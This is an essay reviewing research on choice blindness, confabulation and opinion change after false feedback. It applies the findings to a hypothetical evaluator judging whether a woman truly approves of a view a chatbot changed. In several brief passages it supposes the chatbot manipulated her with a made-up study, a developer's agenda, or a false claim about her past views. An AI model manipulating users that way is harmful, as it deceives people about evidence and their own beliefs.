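If people keep quiet because they trust the experimenter, they should speak up more when the experimenter seems unreliable. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this. In each, people chose between faces on a computer and could click a button to reject the face shown as their choice, as in the cursor experiment. The swaps came at the same three points as in the card trick.

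The first experiment had 77 students in three groups. For two of the groups, a fake Windows error message appeared after the eighth trial, and an actor playing a researcher came to fix it. He was confident and capable with one group, and with the other he admitted that he didn't really know how to deal with this kind of error. Before the interruption, all three groups reported between 11% and 15% of swaps. At the next swap, 44% of those who had met the incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had met neither. By the last swap, the differences were no longer significant.

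The second experiment moved the actor to the waiting room, where he posed as another participant and either praised or criticized the laboratory. Of the people who heard him criticize it, 25% reported the first swap, compared with none of those who heard him praise it. The third experiment, run online with 442 people, varied only the wording of the welcome message. Again, the people with less reason to trust the experimenters reported more of the first swaps, and again the effect soon faded.

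Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap gives people a vague sense that something is wrong, and that they report it only if this sense passes a threshold. The threshold depends on how likely they think a swap is and what they stand to lose by mentioning one. So people can keep quiet without being timid. Suppose Ruth hears her scores and gets a feeling that is 20 times as likely when the scores are wrong as when they are right. If she thinks researchers misread scores once in a thousand times, the chance that these are wrong is only about 2%, and she will sensibly blame her memory. If she thinks this researcher gets one in 20 wrong, the chance is about 51%, and she may well say something.

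These experiments show that reporting depends on more than eyesight and memory, but they don't show how many swaps people noticed. Someone who distrusts the experimenter may look harder at the next face and notice more swaps, and may also be quicker to complain. In the second and third experiments, people who expected incompetence also rejected slightly more of the faces they really had chosen (3.9% against 2.4% in the online experiment), which is some evidence that they were quicker to complain. Marchant and colleagues think their manipulation mainly changed how likely people thought a mistake was, but they can't rule out that it also made a mistake easier to mention. Even with an apparently incompetent experimenter, people reported fewer than half of the swaps.

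### Social pressure

Remington, White and colleagues (2024) also examined social pressure, in *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people*. Some earlier research had found that autistic people conform less to others' opinions, so if people keep quiet about swaps to avoid awkwardness, autistic people should report more of them. The team, which included Johansson and Hall, tested 18 autistic and 32 non-autistic adults (the abstract gives 16 and 21) with five swaps of women's faces over 25 trials. Both groups reported about the same number of swaps, on average no more than two of the five.

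Remington and colleagues conclude that choice blindness is a failure of introspection and not a product of social demands. That conclusion is too strong for a result from 18 autistic people. With so few reports in either group, a difference would have been hard to see, and the researchers didn't measure whether the two groups differed in how they respond to social pressure.

Participants also faced little social pressure against reporting a swap. They only had to tick a box marked "I did not intend to choose this face", one of 20 on the screen. The researcher had pointed out this box beforehand, in case anyone chose the wrong face by mistake, so even someone who noticed a swap and thought they had clicked on the wrong card could have ticked it. Most swaps still went unreported, which is more interesting than the comparison between the groups.

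Vogel's thesis, which sets out the Lund group's case against covert detection, lists several studies in which people who care more about making a good impression, or who comply more readily with others, were no more likely to accept a swap. Grassi and colleagues describe the findings on these traits as mixed. In any case, questionnaires that measure these traits could only detect silence that comes from a compliant personality. Most of the people in Tübingen kept quiet because they had found an innocent explanation, which anyone might do regardless of personality.

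The group also replies that people who accept a swap often later prefer the option they were given, which they would have no reason to do if they were only being polite. Grassi and colleagues answer that some of these people may have knowingly changed their minds when they saw the other option.

A more direct test is to tell people about the swaps in advance. Vogel, Johansson and colleagues (2022), in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, found that people still accept some swapped choices when their task is to catch them. Vogel reports an online experiment of this kind in which 200 people chose between faces and each had eight choices swapped. People who didn't know about the swaps missed 58% of them, while those told to look out for them missed 24%.

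The second group had no reason to be polite or to blame a slip of the finger, so covert detection can hardly account for the 24%. People who aren't looking for swaps presumably notice no more of them than people who are, so at least 24% of swaps probably went unnoticed in the first group too. That is about two-fifths of the 58% that people let pass. The other three-fifths could be swaps that people noticed but didn't mention, or swaps that they would have noticed only if they had been looking. For faces on a screen, covert detection may be common, but it probably doesn't explain most choice blindness. There is no comparable estimate for opinions, which are what matter in Ruth's case.

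### What this means for approval

Suppose the researcher tells Ruth that she went from 80 to 40, and Ruth says she is glad the chatbot changed her mind. If she hasn't noticed the mistake, she has lost track of her own view, at least for the moment. Asking her more directly whether she approves won't help, because she will rely on the same false belief about what happened and give the same answer, perhaps with more conviction.

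If she has noticed the change, she still knows her own view but hasn't told the researcher that the record is wrong. She may think that she misread the scale, or that the strange numbers are part of the study. A more direct question may help, particularly if the researcher makes it easy to point out an error. But the results with incompetent experimenters suggest that this would also lead participants to wrongly reject some accurate records, since people who expect mistakes disown a few answers that really are theirs.

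Ruth could also notice the mismatch and then talk herself out of it. The researcher has her answers on file, while Ruth has only a week-old memory, so she decides that she must have said 80. She then accepts the number sincerely, despite having noticed the mismatch. If the researcher asks her directly while she is still in doubt, she might mention it, but once she has settled on 80, she no longer has a doubt to report.

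In each of these cases, Ruth's failure to object does not show that she agrees with what the researcher told her. If an evaluator reads someone a summary of how their views have changed and they don't object, it would be a mistake to record this as approval, whichever explanation of choice blindness is right.

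## Confabulation and rationalization: reasons supplied afterwards

If the researcher asks Ruth why she is glad, she may say that the figures on rents convinced her. How much this should raise an evaluator's confidence in her gladness depends on whether she is remembering what changed her mind or coming up with a reason afterwards. People in the card trick also gave reasons, and some of them were explaining why they had chosen faces they had actually rejected.

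### Four things Ruth could be doing

Two questions help here. Did the figures on rents change Ruth's mind? And does she know whether they did?

| | She knows what moved her | She doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The reason she gives is what moved her | Honest justification | Lucky guess |
| Something else moved her | Lying | Confabulation |

If the figures persuaded her and she remembers her objections weakening as she read the figures, she is giving an honest justification. But she may instead have gone along with her peers after the chatbot mentioned that most people her age support the policy. If she remembers this but talks about rents because it sounds better, she is lying. If she doesn't know that the remark affected her and sincerely credits the figures, she is confabulating. The figures may also have persuaded her, but if she names them only because figures are the sort of thing that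 changes people's minds, her explanation is right by luck.

Rationalization has no cell of its own because it depends on when the person comes up with the reason. Someone who rationalizes first acts or takes a view, then constructs reasons that make it look sensible. During the week, Ruth might work out that apartment blocks would bring enough passengers to keep a bus route open. If she tells the researcher that the bus route changed her mind, she is confabulating, or lying if she knows better. But if she says only that the bus route is a good reason to support the policy, she may well be right.

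The word "rationalization" also suggests that the person has something to protect, whereas confabulation needs no motive. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, distinguish failures of self-knowledge that have a motive, such as pushing away an unwelcome thought, from those that occur because people lack full access to their mental processes.

The table doesn't show that several things may have persuaded Ruth together. Perhaps she would have ignored the same figures from a rude chatbot, and also ignored a friendly chatbot that gave no figures. In that case, the answer "the figures on rents" is true but incomplete, because the chatbot's friendliness also mattered.

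### Four pairs of stockings

The best-known case for doubting people's explanations of their own behavior is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, disguised as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nisbett and Wilson found this by accident, after failing to influence people with smells.

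People explained their choice by citing things like the fabric, and nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have made a difference, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried look.

People also credit things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a graphic description of the baby's messy crib. Readers reported the same emotional impact with or without it, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Ruth could likewise say that a vivid story the chatbot told her had influenced her when it had no effect.

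Nisbett and Wilson propose that people get these answers from theories, often supplied by their culture, about what sort of thing causes what sort of response, rather than by looking inward. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that no one he strongly disliked was at this one.

Nisbett tested this idea with Nancy Bellows. They gave women the file of someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre and varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how the details had affected each rating. Other people, the "observers", guessed how details like these would affect such ratings without seeing a file.

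The table gives the correlations between the readers' average reports and the details' actual effects, and between those reports and the observers' average guesses. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

| Rating | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
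| Sympathy for clients' problems | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers accurately reported what had affected their ratings of intelligence, where everybody agrees on what ought to count. Their reports about the other three ratings were inaccurate. For all four ratings, they reported much the same influences as people who had read nothing. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even an accurate report is no evidence of introspection unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. By that standard, Ruth's answer isn't good evidence of introspection, because a stranger who heard that she had changed her mind about housing after talking to a chatbot might also guess that it was something about rents.

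Another of their experiments suggests that Ruth could get cause and effect backwards. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the warm version found his looks, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group denied that disliking him had affected these ratings, and said his irritating features had made them dislike him. Similarly, Ruth might say she came to trust the chatbot because its arguments were good, when in fact she thought its arguments were good because it was pleasant to talk to.

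### Were the shoppers wrong about themselves?

Choosing between identical stockings is a strange task, and people who can't explain such a choice may be able to explain a more ordinary one. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the shoppers may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also report that they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that they were no better at predicting what would influence people than the participants were at reporting it.

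The result also describes the group, not any one shopper. Even if position made no difference, about 13 of the 52 shoppers would have picked the right-most pair. So some of the shoppers who denied that position had influenced them were probably right, but nobody can tell which ones. The card trick avoids this problem because the experimenter knows in each case that the participant chose the other face.

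A more recent objection is that the shoppers may have been right about everything they could be expected to know. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about the stocking case mistake the psychological causes of a decision for the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may have a habit of looking around before they settle, which would favour whatever they examine last. A shopper with this habit might truthfully report that she felt each pair in turn and that the last seemed the softest, and be wrong only about why it seemed softest.

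This distinction leaves much of self-knowledge intact, but not the part an evaluator most needs. Ruth may know that she weighed rents against parking and decided that rents mattered more, without knowing that they seemed more important because the chatbot left them until last, or because it kept returning to them whenever she mentioned parking. To judge whether the chatbot manipulated her, the evaluator has to know why the argument about rents persuaded her.

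### When observers guess the same thing

Readers and observers gave matching answers in the job-applicant study, but this is weaker evidence of guesswork than it seems. If people's shared theories about their own minds are mostly true, introspection and guesswork will usually give the same answer. Similarly, someone who looks out of the window and someone who has read the forecast may both say that it is raining, and their agreement doesn't show that the first person is guessing.

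That could explain the intelligence ratings, but not the other three, where readers and observers were wrong in much the same way. If readers had been looking inward successfully, they should have done better than the observers. Each reader may still have known something about herself that the averages hid. Suppose all the readers underestimated how much the applicant's looks affected them, as observers would, but those who were more affected reported a bigger effect. These readers would have some self-knowledge that no observer could match, but their average report would still be wrong. The experiment couldn't detect this, because each woman read only one version of the file.

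The correlations are also unreliable, since each is calculated from only five pairs of numbers, one pair for each detail. Critics who reanalysed the data with different statistical tests claimed to find clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes.

Nisbett and Wilson make the more defensible claim that whatever access people have to these processes is often too poor for them to answer accurately when asked shortly afterwards, not that they could never do so. Coaching someone in introspection, or interrupting her in the middle of a decision, might produce better answers, but Ruth has had no coaching and is answering a week later.

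### Comparing explanations word by word

In the original card trick, raters found little difference between explanations of real and swapped choices, but those explanations were very short. Johansson's doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness* (2006), includes a more thorough comparison, *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, which he made with Hall and three others.

Eighty people chose between pairs of faces and explained six of their choices, but for three of these the experimenter had swapped the faces. Some participants answered as briefly as they liked and averaged 20 words. The experimenter encouraged the others to talk for up to a minute, by nodding and asking things like "what else did you think of?", and they averaged 97 words. After excluding detected swaps and some unusable recordings, the researchers had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped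 ones. In one explanation of a swapped choice, a participant says that the woman looks very kind and resembles a good friend.

The researchers compared about 30 features of the wording, including hedges such as "I suppose", pauses, laughter, verb tenses and signs that other researchers use to detect lies. The brief explanations showed no significant differences. In the long ones, people explaining real choices used slightly more nouns (8.9% of words against 7.8%) and slightly more positive adjectives (4.7% against 3.7%). With so many comparisons, a few differences of this size are likely to appear by chance, and neither is significant after the standard correction for multiple comparisons.

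Johansson and his co-authors add that neither difference appeared in the explanations from the original card trick. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those explanations were short and the differences had appeared only in long ones. People who talk for long enough may still speak a little more warmly about a face they really chose.

The researchers also compared the explanations' meanings using latent semantic analysis. A computer gives each word a position in a 150-dimensional space based on which other words appear near it in a large collection of text, so words with similar uses end up close together. The researchers averaged the positions of the words in each explanation, then measured the distance between the average explanation of a real choice and the average explanation of a swapped one. The distance was no larger than they would expect from sorting the explanations at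 random. The same method did distinguish men's explanations from women's, so it could detect some differences.

The method may have been too crude to find the most interesting ones. "Blond" and "dark" appear in similar sentences, so the computer probably puts them close together, although they may describe different faces. The method also ignores word order.

Comparing the wording shows that a listener would have great difficulty telling explanations of real choices from explanations of switched ones by the words alone. It cannot show how many explanations of real choices were true. The two kinds would sound alike if people made up both, but also if people who know their reasons and people who are making them up both describe the face in front of them in ordinary words.

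Brain scans offer some support for the idea that people interpret themselves much as they interpret others. Vogel found that when people explained choices they had never made, they used a network of brain areas also involved in working out what other people think. But the same areas can take part in different processes, so this isn't strong evidence that people explain themselves and others in the same way.

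### When people run out of reasons

People can always find something to say about why they like a face, but the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) describes interviews in which people ran out of reasons. They heard a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex once. Julie and Mark use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

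Most people said this was wrong and mentioned dangers such as birth defects or emotional harm. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, many people dropped these reasons but still said it was wrong, explaining that they just knew it was but couldn't say why. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. He takes it as evidence that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people do most of their reasoning afterwards to defend them.

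Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) reply in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* that people did have reasons. Many of their participants didn't believe the story's claim that the siblings would come to no harm. Others thought incest was wrong whether or not it harmed anyone. After excluding everyone who held either view, the researchers found hardly anyone who condemned the siblings without a reason.

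This is a good objection to the claim that people had nothing to base their judgment on, but a weaker one to the claim that they found their reasons afterwards. Someone who agrees, when a researcher asks, that the siblings might have been hurt may have condemned them for that reason. But someone who condemned them out of disgust would probably agree too.

Both sides give an evaluator reason not to rely on how well Ruth defends herself. She may be glad for a good reason that she can't put into words, and any reason she does give may be one she thought of only when the researcher asked.

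### The case for rationalizing

Some philosophers and psychologists think that making up reasons can do people good. Fiery Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* that people often act from habit, instinct or social norms without reasoning, and that these influences can contain useful information. When a person works out which beliefs and desires would have made her action sensible, and adopts them, she can use that information in later reasoning. For example, someone who has always avoided a certain street at night without thinking about it might conclude that he does so because it is dangerous. That may not be why he avoids it, but he may be right about the street, and he can now warn his friends.

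This works only if whatever produced the behaviour reflected something worth knowing. If Ruth's new view came from years of living in a crowded city, the reasons she constructs may capture something true about housing. If it came from a property developer's chatbot, she will construct reasons for what the developer wanted her to think. Her reasons could sound equally sensible in both cases.

In *Rationalization Is Irrational and Self-Serving, but Useful*, a reply to Cushman, Jake Quilty-Dunn (2020) denies that rationalization has this function when people use it to ease the discomfort of conflicting thoughts. He thinks it protects their picture of themselves as competent, moral and consistent, which helps keep them motivated. If he is right, Ruth's reasons may serve more to reassure her that she isn't gullible than to inform her about housing.

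The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti makes a more modest case in *Stranger than Fiction* (2018). She accepts that confabulated explanations often lead people to adopt other poorly grounded beliefs. But people who confabulate usually have no access to the true explanation, so they can't give a better one. Having some explanation helps them see themselves as competent and largely coherent agents. It can also give other people something to argue with. If Ruth says that the figures on rents convinced her, a neighbour who knows the figures are wrong can tell her so, which he couldn't do if she had only shrugged.

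None of these benefits depends on the explanation being true. Rationalizing may be good for Ruth, and may even improve her later thinking, without showing the researcher what happened in the conversation.

### How far to believe Ruth

Detailed and confident reasons don't show that Ruth's approval is well founded, since people in the face experiments gave about equally detailed and confident reasons for swapped choices and real ones. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people feel sure of an explanation when the possible causes are few, easy to recall and plausible, whether or not those causes had any effect. They also expect explanations to become more stereotyped over time, because people forget what was there and fill in what usually matters. Asking Ruth to elaborate probably won't show whether her approval is well founded, and giving reasons for a view may strengthen it.

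Even if Ruth accurately explains why she changed her mind, her approval still rests on a falsehood if the chatbot persuaded her with a made-up study. The evaluator can find this out by looking for the study, without having to settle how Ruth changed her mind.

Choice blindness experiments show that people can make up reasons for choices they didn't make, but they don't measure how often people give false reasons for choices they did make. Even if made-up reasons look just like real ones, it doesn't follow that all stated reasons are false. In the pension experiment, most explanations given after a swap still described the fund the person had really picked.

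People can also be right without introspecting. The readers in the job-applicant study reported very accurately what influenced their ratings of intelligence, even if they did so by applying a theory. Nisbett and Wilson expect reports to be accurate when the real cause is plausible and easy to recall, and there are few other plausible causes. For example, if a stranger walks up to someone, hits them and leaves, the victim will know why they dislike the stranger.

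Ruth also knows things that no observer does, such as what she paid attention to during the conversation and what she was worried about beforehand. Suppose she told a friend a month ago that she would support apartment blocks if someone showed her that they lowered rents. If the chatbot then gave her accurate figures showing this, and she says the figures changed her mind, she is probably right.

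## How an accepted false choice becomes a real preference

A person can make up a reason and then come to believe it. If the researcher misreads Ruth's score as 35 and she explains why she is wary of the apartment blocks, she may leave the interview warier than she arrived. If she says a week later that she has doubts about the policy, she will be telling the truth, but her answer won't show that the doubts began with a misread number.

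### Swapped faces and later choices

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the card trick with 40 people to see what they would choose afterwards. Participants explained six of their 15 choices, and for three of those six the experimenter had handed them the face they had not chosen. They rated the attractiveness of the face in their hand, then of the other one. They then chose from each of the 15 pairs again, with no swaps, and finally rated every face on its own in random order.

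When the experimenter had handed people the face they chose, they chose it again 93.3% of the time. When the experimenter had swapped it for the other face, they chose their original face again only 56.6% of the time. If they hadn't reported the swap, this fell to 43.8%, so more often than not they picked the face they had first rejected. In the final ratings, on a ten-point scale, people rated their original choice 1.2 points above the other face on ordinary trials but only 0.2 points above it on swapped trials, mostly because they rated the rejected face higher.

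Someone explaining why they chose a face also looks at it for longer, and people often like things more as they become familiar. To test whether familiarity explained the shift in preference, Johansson and colleagues openly handed another 20 people some of the faces they had rejected and asked them to look at each for ten seconds. These people later kept to their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with 88.3% when they had looked at the face they chose, a difference that could be due to chance. Another 20 people went through the card trick without rating any faces, and kept to their original choice 61.6% of the time after a swap and 83.3% otherwise. Familiarity may explain part of the shift, but people shifted more when they believed that the face was their choice.

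Taya and colleagues raised a different objection. In the experiment with ratings, participants always rated the face in their hand first. Someone who rated that face higher just because it came first would seem to have changed their preference, and that rating could influence everything they did later. People's second choices also shifted in the card trick without ratings, though by less, which partly answers the objection.

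Taya and colleagues' own experiment avoids the problem by collecting all the ratings after the last choice. In Singapore, 32 people chose between 20 pairs of faces on a computer. For ten pairs, they did nothing more. For five, they typed an explanation while looking at the face they had chosen, and for the other five, while looking at the face they had rejected. About six minutes later, they rated the faces one at a time. The table shows how far people rated their original choice above the other face, in standard deviations of their own ratings, for the 25 who also completed an online follow-up.

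| | Same day | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Chose without explaining | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained the face they chose | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the face they rejected | 0.38 | 0.55 |

On the same day, a swap narrowed people's preference for their original choice without reversing it. By the follow-up, the three gaps were practically the same. A later paper from the Lund group describes the follow-up as a week after the experiment, but people completed it 9 to 29 days later, 16 on average. The effect had therefore disappeared after about two weeks, but it is unclear whether it lasted for one.

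Twelve people reported at least one swap at the time, usually in their typed explanation. They rated their original choice 0.52 above the other face when they had caught the swap and 0.22 above it when they had missed it. This would fit the idea that noticing a swap protects a preference, but with only 60 trials, the difference could easily be chance.

### Political opinions a week later

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether false feedback would have a more lasting effect on political opinions than on preferences between faces.

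The researchers recruited people on the Lund campus and analysed the answers of 140. Each participant used a tablet to read 12 statements about health care, education and the environment, such as that the state should take back control of schools from local government. Participants marked their agreement with each statement on a line from 0 to 100 and their confidence on another line.

The experimenter then went over four of the answers with the participants. The tablet had moved two of these across the midpoint, to between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85. All the participants read each statement aloud and said where their mark was and how far they agreed or disagreed. Half did only this, which Strandberg and colleagues call acknowledging the answer. The other half also had to say why they held the view, while the experimenter listened without arguing. Anyone who thought an answer was wrong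 could press a button and mark the line again.

A few minutes later, participants rated the same statements on paper, mixed in with new ones. They rated the statements again about a week later, and the experimenters told them about the false answers only after that. A second experiment with 232 people followed the same procedure.

Participants accepted 51.6% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 49.6% in the second. The table shows how often their later answers were on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original ones. The last row combines accepted and corrected answers as an average of the two rows above it, weighted by how common each was.

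| | Experiment 1, minutes later | Experiment 1, a week later | Experiment 2, minutes later | Experiment 2, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |
| Altered and accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered and corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| All altered | 43% | 26% | 36% | 27% |

The experimenters showed people each false answer only once. After a week with their usual friends and news sources, people still took the side opposite their original answer on 41% or 47% of the statements whose false answers they had accepted.

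### Were these opinions weak to begin with?

People who accept a false answer may have had little attachment to the real one. In the first experiment, participants' average confidence in their original answers was 70 out of 100 when they corrected the reversal and 56 when they accepted it. In the second, the averages were 77 and 58. Participants in the first experiment were most likely to correct a reversal when their original answer was both extreme and confident. In the second, extremity and confidence each separately made correction more likely.

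Participants in the second experiment who scored higher on a short test of analytical skill also corrected more false answers, perhaps because they remembered their original answers better or had more worked-out beliefs. The test consists of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Taya and colleagues used the same test and found no such relationship. Political involvement made no difference to how many false answers participants corrected.

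So it is misleading to compare accepted answers with corrected ones, or with all the unaltered ones. If Ruth has no firm view about who should run schools, she may accept a false answer today and give a different answer next week without the first causing the second. The same problem applies to the finding that people chose their original face again more often after swaps they had noticed (82.5%) than after ones they had missed (43.8%), because people may be more likely to notice a swap when they have a strong preference.

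Comparing all altered answers with all unaltered ones avoids this. The experimenters chose at random which statements to alter, so weak opinions should be about equally common in both groups. A week later, 26% of altered answers and 12% of unaltered ones were on the opposite side in the first experiment, and 27% and 17% in the second. The false feedback therefore moved 10–14% of all altered answers to the opposite side for at least a week.

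The average movement can be treated the same way. In the first experiment, altered answers moved 12.8 points further towards the opposite side than unaltered ones within minutes. If correcting a false answer cancels its effect, all of this movement came from the 51.6% that people accepted, and those answers must have moved by

$$\frac{12.8}{0.516} \approx 25 \text{ points}$$

because of the feedback. The accepted answers had in fact moved about 24 points, so weak opinions can't explain much of the immediate shift. After a week, the same calculation gives about 9 points in the first experiment and 15 in the second.

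Johansson and colleagues made a similar comparison with faces. They grouped trials by whether the experimenter had presented the left or the right face as the participant's choice, regardless of which one the participant had chosen. Because the experimenter swapped the faces in half of the trials where people explained their choice, participants were equally likely to receive either face, whichever one they preferred. The two groups should therefore have started with the same preferences on average. In the second round, people tended to choose the face they had received in the first. This analysis includes the swaps people noticed, so leaving out people with strong preferences can't explain the result.

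*How to change the opinion on opinion change*, a project report by the choice blindness researchers, claims that the lasting shifts dispel the objection that people's answers were so shallow as to be more or less random. The shifts do count against randomness, and so does the fact that people mostly stayed on the same side when nobody altered their answers. But an opinion can be shallow without being random. Someone could give the same answer about schools every week for a year because nothing has made them reconsider it, and then give the opposite answer just as steadily once they think it is their own.

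### A changed opinion or a remembered answer?

Strandberg and colleagues measured ratings, so a participant who believes she marked 25 last time may mark close to 25 again without thinking about schools at all. They suggest that people rely on two conflicting memories, one of the original answer and one of the false answer. If people gave both equal weight, their new answers would fall halfway between the two, which is roughly where they fell after a few minutes. The false answer can get into memory. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, when people had accepted altered statements, 68% of their later answers on a memory questionnaire had moved in the false direction.

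For Ruth, this may matter less than it seems. People often work out what they think partly by recalling what they thought before, and if she votes based on a view she wrongly remembers holding, her vote counts the same. Psychologists disagree about why the shift happens. Some attribute it to the discomfort of conflicting thoughts, and others to people inferring their views from what they seem to have said.

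However, a false answer doesn't always affect related opinions. *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) describes two experiments during the 2016 American election in which researchers altered people's comparisons of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on traits such as trustworthiness, making people look less partisan. Most people accepted the altered answers, and many explained them by saying they were open-minded. But their overall ratings of the candidates afterwards were no different from those of people whose answers weren't altered. If Ruth accepts a false answer about parking, she may change her mind about parking and still support the apartment blocks.

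### Arguing for the false answer

In an example from Strandberg's thesis, a man had marked 85 for making it legal to download copyrighted material for personal use, but the tablet showed his answer as 10. Defending the 10, he said it might be strange for him to be against free downloads, since he downloaded things all the time. But when he thought about the income lost by people working in the entertainment industry, it felt wrong. He ended by saying he felt very split.

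People who defended a false answer in this way moved further towards it than people who only acknowledged it. Strandberg and colleagues combined their two experiments in a single analysis, and adding up its estimates gives the average number of points by which answers moved towards the false position:

| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and only acknowledged | 19.6 | 10.5 |
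| Accepted and argued for | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Corrected, acknowledging group | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected, arguing group | 3.9 | 1.7 |

Among people who accepted the false answer, the shift after a week was almost twice as large in those who had argued for it. But arguing also seems to have helped some people notice the false answer. In both experiments, those who had to give reasons corrected about 10 percentage points more of the altered answers, although this difference wasn't significant once the researchers controlled for confidence and attitude strength. If arguing removed people with firm opinions from the comparison, those who remained would have been easier to move anyway. When Strandberg and colleagues included every altered answer, arguing increased the shift by only about 3 points, which wasn't significant in either experiment.

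A rough calculation shows how much of the difference the weeding out could explain. Out of every 100 altered answers, people who only acknowledged them accepted about 55, and people who argued accepted about 45. Suppose arguing only led people to catch those extra ten, and that the ten would not have moved at all. The remaining 45 would then have moved about 24 points on average instead of 20, but they actually moved 30. On these assumptions, weeding out explains less than half of the difference, and arguing itself explains the rest. The estimate is uncertain because Strandberg and colleagues put the extra movement from arguing at 9.8 points, with a 95% range of roughly 3 to 16, and at the bottom of that range weeding out could explain all of it.

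It isn't clear why arguing would have this effect. In the second experiment, people spent between 36 seconds and about four minutes on their explanations, and those who spoke for longer about an accepted answer didn't shift their views more. Strandberg infers that much of the effect comes from committing oneself aloud. But the people who only acknowledged their answers had also told the experimenter aloud that they agreed or disagreed. Perhaps finding one good reason is enough, and further talk adds little.

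For answers that people eventually corrected, though, the longer they spent on one before correcting it, the further they later moved towards the false position. The researchers' informal impression was that these people often began to argue for the false answer and then backtracked. If so, people can reject a false answer and still be slightly persuaded by the argument they started to make for it.

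### Asking Ruth why she is glad

Suppose the researcher asks Ruth why she is glad that the chatbot changed her mind, and then asks her to rate how glad she is from 0 to 100. She will have spent a minute or two arguing that the change was good before she gives the rating. If arguing for an opinion can strengthen it, arguing for her approval may strengthen that too, in which case the researcher will record more approval than she felt before the interview.

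Nobody in these experiments was explaining why they approved of a change, so this is an extrapolation. It is also uncertain whether giving reasons strengthens opinions people really hold. In Taya and colleagues' experiment, people who explained a real choice of face preferred it more strongly a few minutes later than people who had only chosen, although they had also spent longer looking at the face. Strandberg and colleagues found no such effect for political opinions. People who argued for their own unaltered answers gave much the same answers later as people who only acknowledged theirs.

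If the political results are the better guide, asking Ruth for reasons will have little effect on her approval when she understands what happened to her and has already made up her mind about it. It will have more effect when she has accepted a false account, for example because the researcher misreported her scores or the chatbot told her that she had always really supported the policy. Asking for reasons would then strengthen her approval in the cases where an evaluator has the least reason to trust it.

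The researcher should still ask for reasons, because people who have to explain themselves also seem to catch more mistakes. Ruth might begin to say why she is glad and realise that she isn't. But the researcher should ask for the rating first, and treat any rise after the explanation as a possible effect of the interview.

Telling Ruth about a mistake may not remove its effect. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people made blind choices between faces they had liked equally and came to like the "chosen" ones more, even after learning that their choices had been random. The experiment tested only faces, and people may be more willing to give up an opinion once they know where it came from.

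Ruth may also have explained her new view before the researcher arrives. If the chatbot finished by asking what had convinced her, or if she spent the week defending the view to her neighbours, a rating at the start of the interview would already reflect those arguments.

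## Cognitive dissonance and the rise in liking after a choice

False feedback can change people's opinions, but nobody misled Ruth about her answers, which did move from 30 to 65. What she has done since may still make her approve of the change more than she otherwise would. Suppose that three days after talking to the chatbot, she speaks in favour of the apartment blocks at a public meeting, in front of several neighbours.

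### Discomfort or inference?

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people ease the discomfort of conflicting thoughts, which he called cognitive dissonance, by changing one of them. Ruth told the meeting that the city should allow apartment blocks, but on the way home she still worries about parking. Since she can't take back the speech, she can ease the conflict by deciding that parking isn't much of a problem and that the chatbot helped her by getting her past that worry.

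Daryl Bem offered a rival explanation in the 1960s, called self-perception theory. He thought that people who are unsure of their own attitudes work them out much as an outsider would, by looking at what they do. Ruth remembers giving up an evening to speak for the policy and concludes she must feel strongly about it. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, describe how this can go wrong. A shopper isn't sure whether she likes a brand of shampoo but remembers buying it before. She assumes she had a good reason and buys it again, forgetting that she was in a rush that day or that it was on offer.

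Festinger's and Bem's theories both predict that people will come to favour what they have chosen or defended. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* points out that the theories differ over whether an unpleasant feeling drives the change. If Festinger is right, Ruth has a motive to be glad. Under Bem's theory, she may have no motive and be drawing an honest conclusion from poor evidence, so it might help to remind her that she only went to the meeting because a friend needed a lift.

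### Arguing for the other side

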